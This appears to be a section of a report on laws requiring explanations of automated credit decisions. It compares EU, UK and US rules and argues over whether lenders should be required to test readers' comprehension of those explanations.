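The Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. Its six types of explanation cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data used, and the steps taken to make the system fair, to make it safe and accurate, and to consider its impact. It advises organisations to choose among them based on the setting, the stakes, the urgency and the audience, and to put the most relevant ones first. This approach fits what novices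 asked about better than a scheme that runs only from features to formulas. But the guidance is not a statutory code, and the regulator put it under review after Parliament changed the law on automated decisions in June 2025.

### Who has to show that anyone understood?

| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | Procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | In force | None required |
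| Consumer Credit Directive | Clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment | Applies since November 2026 | None required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but probably of little use before December 2027 | None required |
| US credit law | Specific principal reasons | In force | None required |
| UK Consumer Duty | Information that customers are likely to understand and can use | In force | Testing "where appropriate" |
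| IEEE 7001 | Functions suited to each audience | Voluntary | None; it assesses the system |
| UK guidance on AI decisions | Types of explanation suited to the audience | Non-binding; put under review in 2025 | None required |

Only the Consumer Duty comes close to requiring evidence that readers understand, and that evidence comes from a sample of customers, not from the person who received the letter. The European rules use words such as "intelligible" and "comprehensible", which describe an effect on readers, but leave judges and regulators to decide by reading the text themselves. Lawyers read difficult documents for a living, so they are unusually bad at judging what most applicants would understand.

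BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) warns that the AI Act's right to explanation could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that an explanation must enable people to spot a possible breach of their rights and complain about it. It asks for official guidelines and for companies to explain decisions without waiting to be asked. It doesn't ask for explanations to be tested with readers, although its standard is hard to apply without such tests.

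By contrast, EU legislators have recently loosened a related duty. The AI Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who operate AI systems knew enough about AI. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes, organisations now only have to support the development of that knowledge, and the amended text adds that they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

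### Should the law require comprehension tests?

The main argument for requiring tests with readers is that nobody can tell from a text alone whether its readers will understand it. The designers of the jaundice app didn't foresee how health workers would misread it, and a judge wouldn't have either. Testing is also cheap compared with what a large lender spends on sending letters. At an assumed €5 a reader, testing two versions on 250 people each costs €2,500.

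EU medicines law offers a precedent. For about twenty years, it has required companies to consult patients about the leaflet in each pack. The European Commission's guideline describes a test with 20 people, at least 16 of whom should be able to find and understand each item they are asked about. Companies have complied with the consultation requirement for thousands of products.

The same example shows how weak a pass mark can be. If only 70 per cent of readers could answer a question, the leaflet would pass on that question 24 per cent of the time, and a company allowed three attempts would have a 56 per cent chance of passing at least once. A leaflet that 80 per cent of readers could understand would fail 37 per cent of the time. Larger samples reduce these errors, but they don't stop a company from asking easy questions or putting the answers in the text.

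A more serious objection is that comprehension may be the wrong thing to require. In the credit card experiment, the exact rule got the highest comprehension score, but people caught the fewest bad decisions with it. A law that rewarded comprehension could therefore push lenders towards the exact rule. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Edwards and Veale argued in 2017 that an accurate account isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

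A lender could also use a test result as a defence. If 85 per cent of readers understood the letter and Rosa didn't, the lender might point to the 85 per cent, even though the right to an explanation belongs to her. Testing each applicant would be worse, since people who had been refused would also have to take a test, and the lender might blame them for failing it. Small lenders would find repeated testing expensive, because they would need a new round each time they changed the formula or translated the letter.

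Most of these objections are to badly designed tests, which a legal duty could rule out. The regulator, not the lender, could write the questions and include letters with planted errors, so that a version passes only if readers challenge wrong decisions and accept right ones. Lenders could publish every result, including failed attempts, and the law could state that a pass proves nothing about an individual complaint. The duty could apply only to firms that send large numbers of refusals. Smaller firms could adapt a letter that the regulator has tested, though they would still need to check their version with a few readers.
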